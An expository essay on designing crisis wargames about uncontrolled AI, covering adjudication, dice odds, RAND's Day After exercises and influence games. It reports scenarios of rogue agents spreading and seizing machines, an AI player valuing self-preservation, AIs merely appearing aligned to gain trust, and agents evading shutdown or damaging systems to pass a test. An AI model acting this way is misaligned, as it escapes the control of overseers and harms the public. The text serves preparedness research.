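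Free judgement also changes how people play. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by a game designer, describes a test in Berkeley of The Endgame, in which about 40 players act as AI companies, governments, investors and others. The game master's discretion was almost the only limit on what a team could do in a turn, so players could not tell in advance whether they would be allowed to do things like build chip factories in the Texas desert. Teams in that position tend to choose what they think the game master will accept, so the notes record their guesses about the game master.

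In matrix games, which Chris Engle invented, the players help decide whether an action succeeds. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* describes a player giving reasons why an action should succeed, the opposition giving reasons why it should not, and a referee then setting a probability and rolling dice. Everyone at the table contributes knowledge, so a police officer can correct an engineer, and the arguments are useful to the designers whatever the result of the roll. The method is slow because the whole group has to sit through each dispute. It also favours people who argue well, and a false argument will go unchallenged if everyone present believes it.

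The referee still chooses the final number. *Wargaming for Security Analysis*, a set of teaching slides, gives an example in which a governor orders people to leave the coast before a hurricane. The governor cites the forecast, the buses standing ready and the deaths in an earlier storm. A mayor replies that the roads will jam within six hours and that 30 per cent of residents have no transport. The umpire rules that 60 per cent of people comply, a figure neither side had argued for. Someone could compare that figure with past hurricane evacuations, but there is no past AI catastrophe to compare with a ruling in an AI game. The software in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) allows a language model to make the ruling instead, but that ruling would also be a guess, because nobody has observed such a catastrophe.

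In a scripted game, the designers decide the outcomes in advance, so the restored records become corrupted again at noon even if the central bank took every precaution. Rex Brynen, a political scientist at McGill University, notes that many emergency exercises are heavily scripted, which he thinks suits practising skills and meeting colleagues better than deep discussion. A script can still help exploration by bringing every group to the same later decision. The lack of observed outcomes does limited harm if the designers present the corruption as a premise, but nobody can then learn from the game whether the precautions would have mattered. Players may also stop trying if they notice that their actions have no effect.

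Some games have no adjudication. In RAND's Day After exercises, players act as members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, which brings together the president's senior security officials. They recommend a response to the crisis, and organizers can record the recommendation without ruling on whether it would have worked. However, players never see the consequences of their choice, so a plan with a hidden flaw can look as good as a sound one.

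In a crisis among people, the players can decide much of what happens without an umpire. When the private security firm in the imagined run blamed the foreign government, the player acting for that government withdrew its offer of server logs, so nobody had to estimate how it would react. The white cell needs to rule only on what no player controls, such as software, markets and the public. Adding a role can therefore replace an umpire's guess with a decision by someone who knows that role, though the result is only as good as that person's understanding of it.

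### A matrix-game move, with dice

Suppose that on the third day of the payments crisis, the ministry announces that by the following night, hosting firms in three countries will have switched off every rented machine that carries a copy of the program. It gives three reasons: the AI company has extracted a pattern from its own logs that the firms can use to recognise the program, the firms don't want it on their machines, and the two largest firms have worked with the police before.

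The foreign government's player answers that firms on its territory cannot cut off paying customers based only on another country's claim. The AI company's player adds that the pattern fits the company's own escaped agent, but nobody has shown that this agent is the intruder.

The umpire in this game uses two dice, and a move succeeds on a total of 7 or more. Of the 36 equally likely rolls, 21 total at least 7, so the chance of success is 58 per cent. If the umpire thinks the ministry had the better arguments, the ministry gets one point of advantage and needs only 6, which raises its chance to 26 in 36, or 72 per cent. If the legal objection seems stronger, the ministry gets one point of disadvantage and needs 8, which lowers its chance to 15 in 36, or 42 per cent. Two sensible umpires could hear the same exchange and disagree about which side argued better, so the ministry's chance could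 be 72 per cent with one and 42 per cent with the other.

The ministry's plan works only if the firms find the copies and switch them off, and the restored records then stay clean. If the same modifier applies to all three steps, the umpire cubes the chance of one step succeeding to get the chance that the whole plan succeeds.

| Modifier | Total needed | Chance of one success | Chance of three in a row | Average number of full successes in 12 runs |
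|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point of advantage | 6 | 72% | 38% | 4.5 |
| None | 7 | 58% | 20% | 2.4 |
| One point of disadvantage | 8 | 42% | 7% | 0.9 |

Changing one point of disadvantage to one point of advantage makes the plan about five times as likely to work. It also determines which part of the crisis the designers see. With a point of advantage, they can expect four or five groups out of twelve to deal with the aftermath of a successful clean-up. With a point of disadvantage, they may not see any group do so, and could easily conclude that such crises don't reach that stage.

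Modifiers are less troublesome when someone can calibrate them. In Mouat's example, a marksman hits on a roll of 8 or less on a ten-sided die, but needs 7 or less if the target is moving, which lowers the chance of a hit from 80 to 70 per cent. A sceptic can check those figures by counting hits at a firing range, but no one can run a similar test to find how much the ministry's good relations with two hosting firms should change a roll.

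Multiplying the three chances also assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. The steps might instead all depend on one hidden fact, such as whether the program disguises itself. If that fact settled all three, the umpire should roll only once, and the chance without a modifier would be 58 per cent, about three times the chance with three separate rolls.

There is still a case for dice, because they stop the umpire from choosing the ending and force the umpire to state a probability that others can dispute. Mouat similarly recommends asking people who call an outcome "definite" or "impossible" for a percentage. An umpire who simply announces that the hosting firms cooperate has assumed a 100 per cent chance of it, and probably nobody will write that assumption down. But Mouat also acknowledges that chance can distract from the players' decisions when those matter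 most, as they do in an exploratory game.

### What to do with a ruling that nobody can check

Designers should at least write the assumption beside the ruling, with any objections to it. The entry for the ministry's move might read: "Hosting firms abroad act within a day on a foreign ministry's request. We have no evidence for this, and the foreign government's player disagrees." What the players do next is then a finding that depends on the assumption. For example, if the firms cooperate within a day, the central bank delays its restore. A lawyer who has never seen the game can later check whether the assumption is realistic.

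Before rolling, the white cell can also ask the players what they would do under each rival rule. For example, it asks the ministry what it would do if its plan had a 38 per cent chance of working, and what it would do at 7 per cent. The ministry might approach the hosting firms either way, because asking takes little effort, so the fivefold difference would not affect its decision. Or it might give up on the settlement system at 7 per cent and spend the day arranging for employers to pay wages in cash. In that case, the designers have found a decision that depends on a probability nobody knows, and officials should investigate before a crisis how quickly hosting firms can act on such a request and what would stop them.

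Brynen favours short, simple games partly because organisers can repeat them with different parameters and different people. But a group that replays a move may stick to its first answer for the sake of consistency. If a new group plays instead, the designers cannot be sure whether a different outcome came from the changed rule or from the different people.

Where success and failure lead to different decisions, the designers can branch the game and play both. Half the players can continue from a successful clean-up and half from a failed one, or everyone can play one and then the other. Three rulings with two possible results each give eight endings, more than most groups can play in a day. In the payments game, the question most worth branching on is whether the program is still running, because the ministry's plan for the first day depended on it.

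Sometimes it is best to end the game at the decision and leave the outcome open. If the designers want to know what information officials would demand and who would object to the officials' plan, they have their answer once the ministry has chosen and explained why. Playing on would add an invented success or failure, which the players would remember better than the reasoning. But stopping there hides later effects, such as what the hosting firms' other customers do when their machines shut down, so it is better suited to studying decisions than consequences.

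### Who plays the AI?

The program's goals, if it has any, may affect whether the hosting firms can remove it. When designers choose how to represent the AI, they take a position on this, sometimes without noticing.

Designers can make the AI a background event. It acts in the opening or in an inject, and the players respond, as they do in RAND's exercises. This needs hardly any theory of AI motives, because the AI does damage but does not react to the players. The players' reactions to one another can still be informative. But this kind of game cannot show whether a response would provoke the AI, and it suits accidents better than an adversarial AI.

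Even a bare announcement that AGI exists relies on assumptions about what it can do. *AGI Animals Wargame* describes a game that the organisation Sentient Futures ran in Warsaw in September 2025 for 19 leaders of the animal movement. After the second of four rounds, the organisers announced that American companies had built AGI. Some players had organised a strike by vegan employees at an AI company over the use of its technology in farming, and it worked briefly. Once AGI arrived, the employees became replaceable and the US government ordered the company to fire them. The players came up with the strike themselves, but the workers lost their leverage largely because of the assumption that AGI can take over their jobs as soon as someone announces it.

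Other designers treat AI as a level of technology that rises as companies invest. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* proposes that each new model should earn money for its developer and carry some chance of becoming dangerous. The AI team would gain abilities in tiers and become virtually unstoppable at around the sixth. The AI's motive is little more than a probability attached to each model. This design is useful for studying investment and racing because players can weigh a gain against a risk. However, if humanity loses every run that reaches the sixth tier, the rules produced that result by design.

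An umpire can also control the AI as an actor, following a rule such as "make more copies whenever someone starts switching machines off". The rule assumes the AI has one fixed motive, or at least one fixed habit. Players see only the behaviour, which is all that real investigators might see at first. The same person then decides both what the AI attempts and whether it succeeds, so it is safer to have one member of the white cell choose the AI's moves and another, who doesn't know its aims, rule on them.

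The fullest way to represent the AI is to assign it to a player with hidden goals. The best-known example comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people. According to its *About Us* page, the group has run more than 30 iterations of its tabletop exercise. Each takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Participants have included congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

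Play starts in April 2027 of the scenario. An American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any person. China has stolen its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and can run its own copy. The group starts there because it thinks this is the last point where its scenario is close to a robust prediction. What happens next depends on the players and the facilitator. Most runs end with superintelligence, which follows human intentions in some runs but not others. Cyberattacks always occur, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few runs have escalated to a world war.

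*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a run in which Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, played the AI. He first rolled dice for the AI's values and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own preservation ahead of doing right by humanity. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI grew more capable at the pace set out in *AI 2027*.

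Adler, who played the AI, recognized that he was not a superintelligence and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's. Even if he outwitted the government, that would not prove a superintelligence could, because a clumsy plan can succeed when the facilitator rules generously. One person also makes the AI more unified than it might be, since a single player has one set of intentions and cannot be in a thousand places at once. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up work and got in one another's way. A reader of the megagame proposal suggested letting an online audience play the AI together, which would give it more capacity to plan and perhaps some of that disorder.

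Rolling dice to set the AI's values makes one large uncertainty visible and keeps players from knowing at the outset whether to trust the AI. It also assumes that the AI has stable values that can be written on a card, and that the designers' list includes the right ones. The designers also choose the odds, so a count of good and bad endings over 30 runs partly reflects those odds.

*AI #92* (Mowshowitz, 2024) gives an example from an earlier version of the exercise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, played the head of OpenAI until that character lost a power struggle on a die roll, and then he played Elon Musk. He says the game ended well only because the initial roll had given the AIs something close to true morality. He thinks misaligned AIs are far more likely, and that with them the game would have ended badly. He also found that the outcome depended heavily on when certain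 abilities appeared, above all superhuman persuasion.

Another of his observations depends less on the dice. Players drifted towards trusting the AIs with their decisions because anyone who held back expected to lose to those who did not. The AIs only had to appear helpful and aligned. This observation is about how people compete, so it could hold whatever the AIs' values were. But it assumes, as the scenario did, that delegating brings a decisive advantage. A designer could test how much that assumption matters by making AI advice only slightly better than human advice and seeing whether players still delegate.

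Giving an AI player hidden goals may also produce scheming that a real system wouldn't do. Players told that they secretly value self-preservation will start plotting, because that is how people play such roles. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, did their damage while trying to pass a test. Designers can rerun the same opening with an AI player whose only instruction is "complete your assigned task", or with an AI that is harmless though nobody knows it. If the government makes the same decisions every time, those decisions don't depend on the AI's motives. The reruns may also show the government destroying a harmless system, which is useful to know.

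The briefing has to tell the people playing the AI team what they represent, even though real officials could be unsure what they were facing. Some players in The Endgame test could not work out whether the three-person AI team was a superintelligence or a group of criminals misusing powerful models.

Designers who reuse an exercise inherit its assumptions. Sentient Futures adapted its animal game from the AI Futures Project's game and kept a race between the United States and China. Every run of the adapted game converged on escalation between the two countries, but because the race was inherited, these endings are weak independent evidence that races escalate. The organisers said that if they ran the game again, they would push more of the players' actions towards animals and away from the race.

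### Winning, hiding and running out of time

Victory conditions set players' goals. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* compares a game without them to one in which each team has its own and everyone else loses if the AI achieves its aim. It finds the game without them more scientific but less satisfying to play. For exploration, leaving them out is usually safer. A team told that it wins by having the most computing power will race for it, which shows only that the team followed its instructions. If a role needs an aim, the briefing can include several that conflict, such as keeping the banks open and keeping an ally, and let the player choose between them.

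Secret moves let players deceive each other, as rivals would in any realistic crisis. In a matrix game they weaken the adjudication, because the players best placed to object to an argument never hear it. *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (Mouat, 2020) includes secret arguments among the things facilitators have to manage. One solution is to let the umpire consult a specialist who isn't playing, and then read out the secret moves in the debrief so opponents can say what they would have challenged.

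Time limits affect behaviour more than players tend to notice. The rules of a game for a retreat held by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, allow 30 seconds for the briefing and two minutes each for open discussion, private discussion and submitting a move. At that pace, hardly anyone will consult an ally or ask for evidence, so a finding that governments act alone would be worthless. Longer rounds can mislead too. In Mowshowitz's game, OpenAI's team tried to take its worries about alignment to the president, but the player was busy with geopolitics and did not respond. Mowshowitz enjoyed this as realism. Real presidents are busy, but a half-hour round that stands for several months could produce the same silence even if a real president would have found time for the meeting. Running the round again with twice the time would help to show whether the time limit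 was the cause.

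## What do crisis games about an uncontrolled AI reveal?

RAND's Day After exercises stop before anyone learns whether the players' plan would have worked, so their results are what the players argued about and what they asked for. Rich Girven, who works on the series, reported in 2025 that his team had run exercises 52 times in a year, using nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

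### A Day After exercise, step by step

The format is deliberately light, taking two hours and requiring no preparation from the 10 to 16 players. In the version most relevant here, they act as members of the Principals Committee, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. Players represent the interests and duties of a post but need not imitate anyone who has held it.

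In turn 1, a specialist briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about an unfolding crisis and takes their questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the United States should try to achieve, the options that the players' fictional staffs have drafted, and what each option might lead to. The players recommend one course of action to the president. In turn 2, a second briefing describes how the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and the group discusses it in the same way. Finally, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first recommendations.

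A notetaker listens throughout the exercise for key issues, capabilities and playbooks. Key issues are the judgements that the players' recommendations depend on, such as who launched an attack. Capabilities are things the players wish the government could do. Playbooks are response plans that somebody should have written and checked before the crisis. RAND analysts who watched the exercise later review the notes and compare them across runs.

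The notetaker records both what players ask for and what their discussion implies they would need, so some entries in the published lists are the analysts' inferences. For example, when players asked which machines they could shut down, the analysts inferred that the government needs to know which machines of that kind are in use in the country.

RAND wants these lists because it expects AI policy to evolve through crises. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that the effects of AGI are potentially so large, and so uncertain in form, that the US government is unlikely to deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. The government can still use each list to start preparing now. Analysts can study a key issue, an agency can build a capability, and officials can draft a playbook.

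Judging the players' performance would not suggest any such work. It would also require a standard for a good response to a rogue AI, which nobody has. The short format serves the same purpose as the lists, because the researchers did not know whose experience would be relevant and wanted many different people to play.

### The Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The mix of players varied a great deal.

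| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those were in the last run. They included former deputy secretaries, civil servants and military officials. RAND invited people from the defence, foreign affairs, treasury and commerce departments, and from the intelligence agencies. It looked for a mixture of AI specialists and non-technical policymakers interested in AI, since both would be involved in a real crisis.

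Turn 1 opens with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. The attackers used computer-controlled machines, including driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the equipment that runs water and power supplies. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks worldwide. The government cannot tell who is responsible, and the players have to advise the president on whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

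In Turn 2, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and have started to act for themselves, for example by taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their motives.

This premise goes far beyond the break-in at Hugging Face or any other known incident. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found early signs of the relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. The same article reports a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. The players could take the premise as given without settling that disagreement, but their conclusions apply only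 to a crisis of roughly the size it describes.

### Responses that exclude one another

In all four runs, the players tried to work out who was behind the attack, because the answer would change what they recommended. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war that called for an assertive response to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they might want a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would have to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

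The players considered these responses mutually exclusive. A government rushing forces to the South China Sea will find it very hard to get deep technical cooperation from Beijing in the same week. Smith and colleagues therefore describe attribution as a central need, and players in every run suggested that the government invest in faster ways to analyse and attribute AI-enabled attacks.

In the imagined payments crisis, by contrast, the ministry found that it would spend the first day the same way whoever the attacker was. The two results are compatible because the ministry was trying to contain a fault, while the Principals Committee was deciding about force and alliances, which require a target or a partner. Within the same crisis, one office's decision can depend on who is responsible while another's does not.

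How certain the attribution has to be also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the committee must choose between mobilising against China and cooperating with it. On a harm scale of 0 to 100, mobilising scores 40 if China launched the attack and 90 if a rogue AI did, while cooperating scores 70 and 20. If *p* is the probability that China did it, the expected harm is 40*p* + 90(1 − *p*) from mobilising and 70*p* + 20(1 − *p*) from cooperating. The two are equal when *p* is 0.7. Cooperating is therefore still the better choice if new evidence raises *p* from 0.3 to 0.6, but mobilising becomes better if *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.8. A facilitator could ask players how sure they would need to be before they recommended force. An attribution team would learn from their answers what standard of proof to aim for, which it could not learn from a general wish for faster attribution.

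The players used the term "no-regret" responses for measures that seemed worth taking whatever the cause. They wanted to strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. In the invented calculation, a measure that lowers each of the four harms by 10 points leaves the threshold at 0.7, so the committee can take it without waiting for the investigators.

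Some of these "no-regret" measures may be right whoever or whatever caused the crisis, and still do harm or provoke another government. Isolating a data centre also cuts off any hospitals or shops that rely on it, and the players asked for estimates of the economic and social side effects of their emergency measures. Strengthening military communications could look to Beijing like preparation for war, which would make later cooperation harder.

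### How much of this did the designers put in?

The game's design partly explains why attribution seemed important. The designers withheld the culprit's identity in turn 1, and the first decision they planned for that turn was how to respond when several candidates might be to blame. Almost any group would have discussed attribution under those conditions, so its coming up in all four runs is weak evidence that it matters.

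The conflict between the responses is more plausibly a discovery, though not clearly one. It depends on China being both a leading suspect and a partner the United States would need. The scenario supplied part of this by having the government consider military options against implicated states and by spreading the attack across the world, so that no country could contain it alone. The players then judged that the United States could not pursue both responses at once. In Ritchey's terms this is an empirical incompatibility, not a logical contradiction, so someone who knows how governments behave could dispute it. They might argue that a country can put its forces on alert and still pass samples of malicious code to its rival through a technical channel.

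The list of options may have made the conflict look sharper than it is. Players received prepared courses of action, and people asked to recommend one from a list tend to treat the entries as alternatives. RAND also made small changes between runs, including to these courses of action, to sharpen the discussion. The changes, which Smith and colleagues do not itemise, may have left the options further apart than the ones officials would really face. They also mean that the four runs are not strict repetitions. When an issue came up in only two of them, as the public's reaction did, the cause could be the different players or the different text.

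Small changes to a game can greatly affect its outcome. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a game in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own aims, and again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the organisers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. The organisers ran each version only a few times, and the players were language models rather than officials, so the results don't measure how much RAND's changes affected its players. They do show why the record of changes should include even the wording of a role's aims.

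Another limit of the Robot Insurgency is that every player was on the American side, so the belief that China would refuse to cooperate during a mobilisation is an American guess. A player who knew Chinese policy and acted for Beijing might have asked for a guarantee about Taiwan in return for cooperation, or offered to share data while both countries kept their forces ready. Either would have given the committee an option that its staff had not drafted.

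Turn 2 also identified the AI as the culprit in every run. Players said what they would do if China were guilty, but they never had to act after learning that it was. Designers could give every group the same turn 1 and prepare three versions of turn 2, one for each culprit. If the groups then chose the responses they had predicted, there would be evidence from decisions, as well as discussion, that responses depend on attribution. It would also be useful to replace China with a suspect whose help nobody needs. If the early responses no longer conflicted, the finding would narrow to the claim that early responses exclude one another when the main suspect is also an indispensable partner. That already seems the most defensible reading of the four runs.

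### What the players found missing

The players asked for much more than attribution. The table lists some of their requests and the number of runs in which each came up.

| What players wanted | Runs | Difficulty or disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A way to shut down selected machines, and not all of them | 4 | Private firms own and run them, and many may be imported |
| A way to counterattack the rogue AI | 4 | Ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area |
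| Backups for systems such as finance, food and health care | 4 | The existing systems might be beyond recovery |
| A back channel to China about rogue AI | 4 | It should exist before the crisis |
| A plan to develop AI for cyberdefence during an attack | 4 | Only some players in each run argued for it |
| Plans for addressing the public | 2 | Players could not agree on what civilians should do |
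| Communications that the AI could not have compromised | 1 | Most other responses require them |

The number of runs in which a point comes up is a poor guide to its importance. In turn 2, all four groups recommended responses that would need large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society. Players in only one group pointed out that the rogue AI had probably compromised the telecommunications they would use to coordinate. This weakness follows from the designers' premise that the agents had spread everywhere, but players still had to recognize what it meant for their plan. One group's observation is enough for an engineer to check whether a government has channels that would survive.

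The disagreement about civilians also seems to have come from the players. Some thought the threat might justify civilians destroying dangerous machines themselves, as a kind of civil defence. Others objected that such vigilantism could wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Neither of the two groups that discussed this reached a consensus. Better attribution would not resolve the disagreement, because the two sides differed over how to respond to the same culprit.

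Two of the wishes in the table could also conflict. A government that wants to develop defensive AI during the attack needs working data centres, but it may have just isolated some of the ones it needs. A later run could make players choose which centres stay on.

When players wish for a capability, it shows that they felt its absence, but it doesn't show that the capability would work. For instance, players wanted shutdown switches, and some said these would have to be physically part of the machines, because an AI that controls a machine could ignore a command sent over the network. Others worried about security and civil rights, and about whether the government could work with so many manufacturers. No one built a switch or tried to defeat one. An attacker might also use the switches to cause the shutdown it wanted.

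Rapid attribution might produce a wrong report, or one with only 65 per cent confidence, rather than the clear answer players may imagine when they ask for it. Smith and colleagues planned further runs in which players can analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or in which the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. Such runs can test whether having these capabilities or protections changes players' decisions, but not whether anyone can build them.

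The wish for response plans deserves particular caution. One of RAND's three questions was which playbooks need to be written, and notetakers listened for them, so almost any run would identify some. Joel Predd, one of the four researchers who reported on the Robot Insurgency, had already written a paper on the urgent need for contingency plans for AGI. In July 2025, almost three months before the Smith and colleagues report appeared, Somani and colleagues, also at RAND, had called for emergency protocols for loss of control. The advice may well be sound, but the games add little evidence for the general claim that governments need plans. They add more support for including particular measures in those plans, such as a way to shut down some machines while keeping others running.

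Several of the wishes, such as backups and secure communications, are not specific to AI either, because they would also help against a human attacker. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an earlier exercise about attacks on information systems, including those that control electric power, money flows and air traffic, and stresses that such a conflict has no front line. The Robot Insurgency adds more about dealing with an opponent that has no government or known purpose. Its players wanted an analysis of the AI's motives so that they could communicate with it, and rules of engagement for a threat that exists mainly in computer networks.

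### The same format with other crises

Games with other scenarios offer a partial check on the Robot Insurgency's findings, since attribution should matter less in them if it mattered only because of that story. In 2026 RAND published a synthesis of 26 such games, played between June 2025 and February 2026, about a period in which social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might collapse. Two of its five scenarios concern energy, one in Europe and the other on the Korean Peninsula. The other three are Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society.

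Cyber Surprise is the closest of the five. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter account of six sessions held in 2025, describes a Chinese AI system called LING MAO that finds and repairs weaknesses in software. American spies start losing their long-standing access to Chinese networks. Within a week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence suggests Beijing is responsible, but the culprit could also be an AI beyond its operators' control or a third party exploiting the confusion.

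Cyber Surprise also left attribution unresolved by design, but its players responded differently. Many argued for aggressive measures, such as sabotaging the Chinese system or using their remaining access before it vanished, and some suggested stealing the model. They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, regardless of who had launched the attacks. So uncertainty about the culprit does not always hold players back. In the Robot Insurgency, players were choosing a response to an attack, whereas many in Cyber Surprise wanted to act against a capability that China had whether or not it was guilty. The scenario also gave them a reason to hurry, because their access was disappearing, so some of the escalation was built into the design. Designers could test this by letting the access last another year.

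RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* also described slow attribution, even though China was behind the campaign in that scenario.

Players in several scenarios also worried that the government could not judge AI systems for itself. In the Robot Insurgency, they noted that most AI talent works for private companies, which the government might need as partners to analyse the attacker. In Cyber Surprise, players lacked reliable intelligence about the Chinese system and did not know how far comparable American models had progressed. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* recommends that governments learn to evaluate advanced AI themselves instead of relying on developers' reports. Its scenarios are about lost jobs and shrinking tax revenue, and they have no unknown attacker to identify. Dependence on companies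 is a more convincing recurring issue than attribution because it appears where the designers had not made it the main problem.

Findings that recur within one series can still mislead. The economic synthesis also draws on 26 games, but both syntheses include the Business and Civil Society scenario and their dates overlap, so they can't be treated as 52 independent games. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games from October 2025 to February 2026, which may also overlap with the others. All these games share a format, and their notetakers look for the same three kinds of material. For the economic games, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and then reviewed the result, so the tool may have influenced the wording of the common themes.

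According to RAND, each game also presents a future in which advances in AGI outpace governance. If players conclude that governments are too slow, they are repeating that premise, and running more games wouldn't change this. They could reach a different conclusion in a scenario where the government has a good plan and the AI improves slowly.

### When better evidence would not settle the matter

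Players in the Robot Insurgency disagreed about a fact that investigators could in principle establish. Two Moonshots, an earlier scenario in the series, produced a different kind of dependency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. In turn 1, players learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend 200 billion dollars to reach AGI within twelve months. In turn 2, an American company claimed to have passed a threshold amounting to AGI and asked the government for support.

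The players' advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how each of them defined AGI. Those who believed that the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage favoured an aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Players also doubted the technical claims about the company's model. Better intelligence would help with those doubts, but two people can agree on everything the model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. A designer could replace the term with a list of tasks the system performs and see how much disagreement remains.

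Some of the disagreement would probably remain even with a definition and a forensic laboratory, because players had different priorities. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or slow down China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. In the notes, this difference can still look like a request for more information unless players have to say what they would do under each possible answer.

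*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) applied the format to biology in a game run ten times with 119 participants. An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' recommendations depended on whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and on whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. They also debated when an act should trigger deterrence or escalation, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

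The highest priority to emerge from ten exercises about advanced AI was better biological surveillance and early warning. This priority has little to do with AI, since health officials would want the same in any pandemic, including one that began in an animal market. The result is useful to a government with a limited budget because the investment would be worthwhile even if the scenario's assumptions about AI were wrong.

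## How is an AI-enabled influence campaign turned into a game?

In a game about a pandemic, the white cell can announce how many people have caught the virus, because real health officials could test for it. An influence campaign is an organised attempt to change what people believe or do, and no test shows who believes something because of it. Parts of an AI-enabled campaign have precedents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert operations use AI to hold written conversations with members of the public. But no such campaign has caused a national emergency, so designers have to invent how the public would respond.

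### Why belief is hard to game

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023) lists 16 ways in which games about influence differ from games about fighting. An attempt at influence can backfire, as when a politician exposes an attempt at coercion, whereas a missile that misses a tank does not strengthen it. A cyberattack can take effect in seconds while economic pressure can take years, so no single turn length suits both. Attitudes can shift with every action, and two teams may draw opposite conclusions from the same report, with no agreed fact to settle the matter.

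The people whose beliefs are at stake also rarely take part in the game. Other players stand in for them, and the ministry warns that any insight remains speculative until someone observes a change of behaviour in the real world. It admits that the field is young. Around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several conventional wargames suggested that a quick Russian victory was unlikely, but the ministry found a notable absence of influence games, which could have examined whether Ukrainians would be willing to resist.

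Genuine protest also makes it hard to measure a campaign's effect. Suppose that on the fourth day of the payments crisis, 2,000 people gather outside the AI company's offices, most of them still waiting for their wages. Investigators discover that a foreign government runs 40 per cent of the accounts that shared the invitation. They still don't know how many people came because of those accounts. It could be 50 or 1,500, and nobody can rerun the week without those accounts.

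Designers who want to explore can leave the number open, as they did with the culprit, and ask each team what it would do if the number were 50 and if it were 1,500. The police might protect the march in both cases, while the foreign ministry would impose sanctions only if the number were 1,500.

### Ways to represent the public

The simplest way to represent an influence campaign is with a score. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of a "sticky" track, where a marker shows an audience's support for its government in five bands from very low to very high. To move the marker, players roll a ten-sided die. They succeed on 8 or less (an 80 per cent chance) from the middle band, 5 or less from the bands on either side, and 3 or less from the end bands, because people with firm views are harder to sway.

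Suppose that each success moves the marker one band and nobody opposes the campaign. Raising support from very low to moderate then takes 5.3 attempts on average (3.3 to leave the bottom band and 2 to leave the next), while raising it from moderate to high takes 1.25. Campaigns will therefore look powerful in a game that starts in the middle of the track and weak in one that starts near the bottom, so the designers' choice of starting band strongly affects the result.

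A score also has to affect what players can do, or they will ignore it. In the Royal Marines' game about the Falklands War, shipping losses reduce public support in Britain. If support falls far enough, the government orders an attack on Goose Green, which the commander would not otherwise have chosen.

Designers can divide the public into groups with separate scores, since a single score would hide that the same speech reassured pensioners and enraged people without wages. They can then draw a diagram of how changes spread between the groups. For a game about an overseas country, a design team working with Britain's Strategic Command used such a diagram to link players' actions to poverty, crime, violence, well-being and migration. The diagram gave a provisional result, players and experts discussed it, and the game controller made the final ruling. The Ministry of Defence reports little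 debate and attributes this to the players' confidence in the technique, though it might also mean that people defer to a printed diagram.

Each arrow in such a diagram is an assumption, and using a computer to follow hundreds of them doesn't make any more reliable. The ministry advises designers not to put numbers on influence unless they have validated formulas for combining the numbers. It adds that existing techniques make the numbers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

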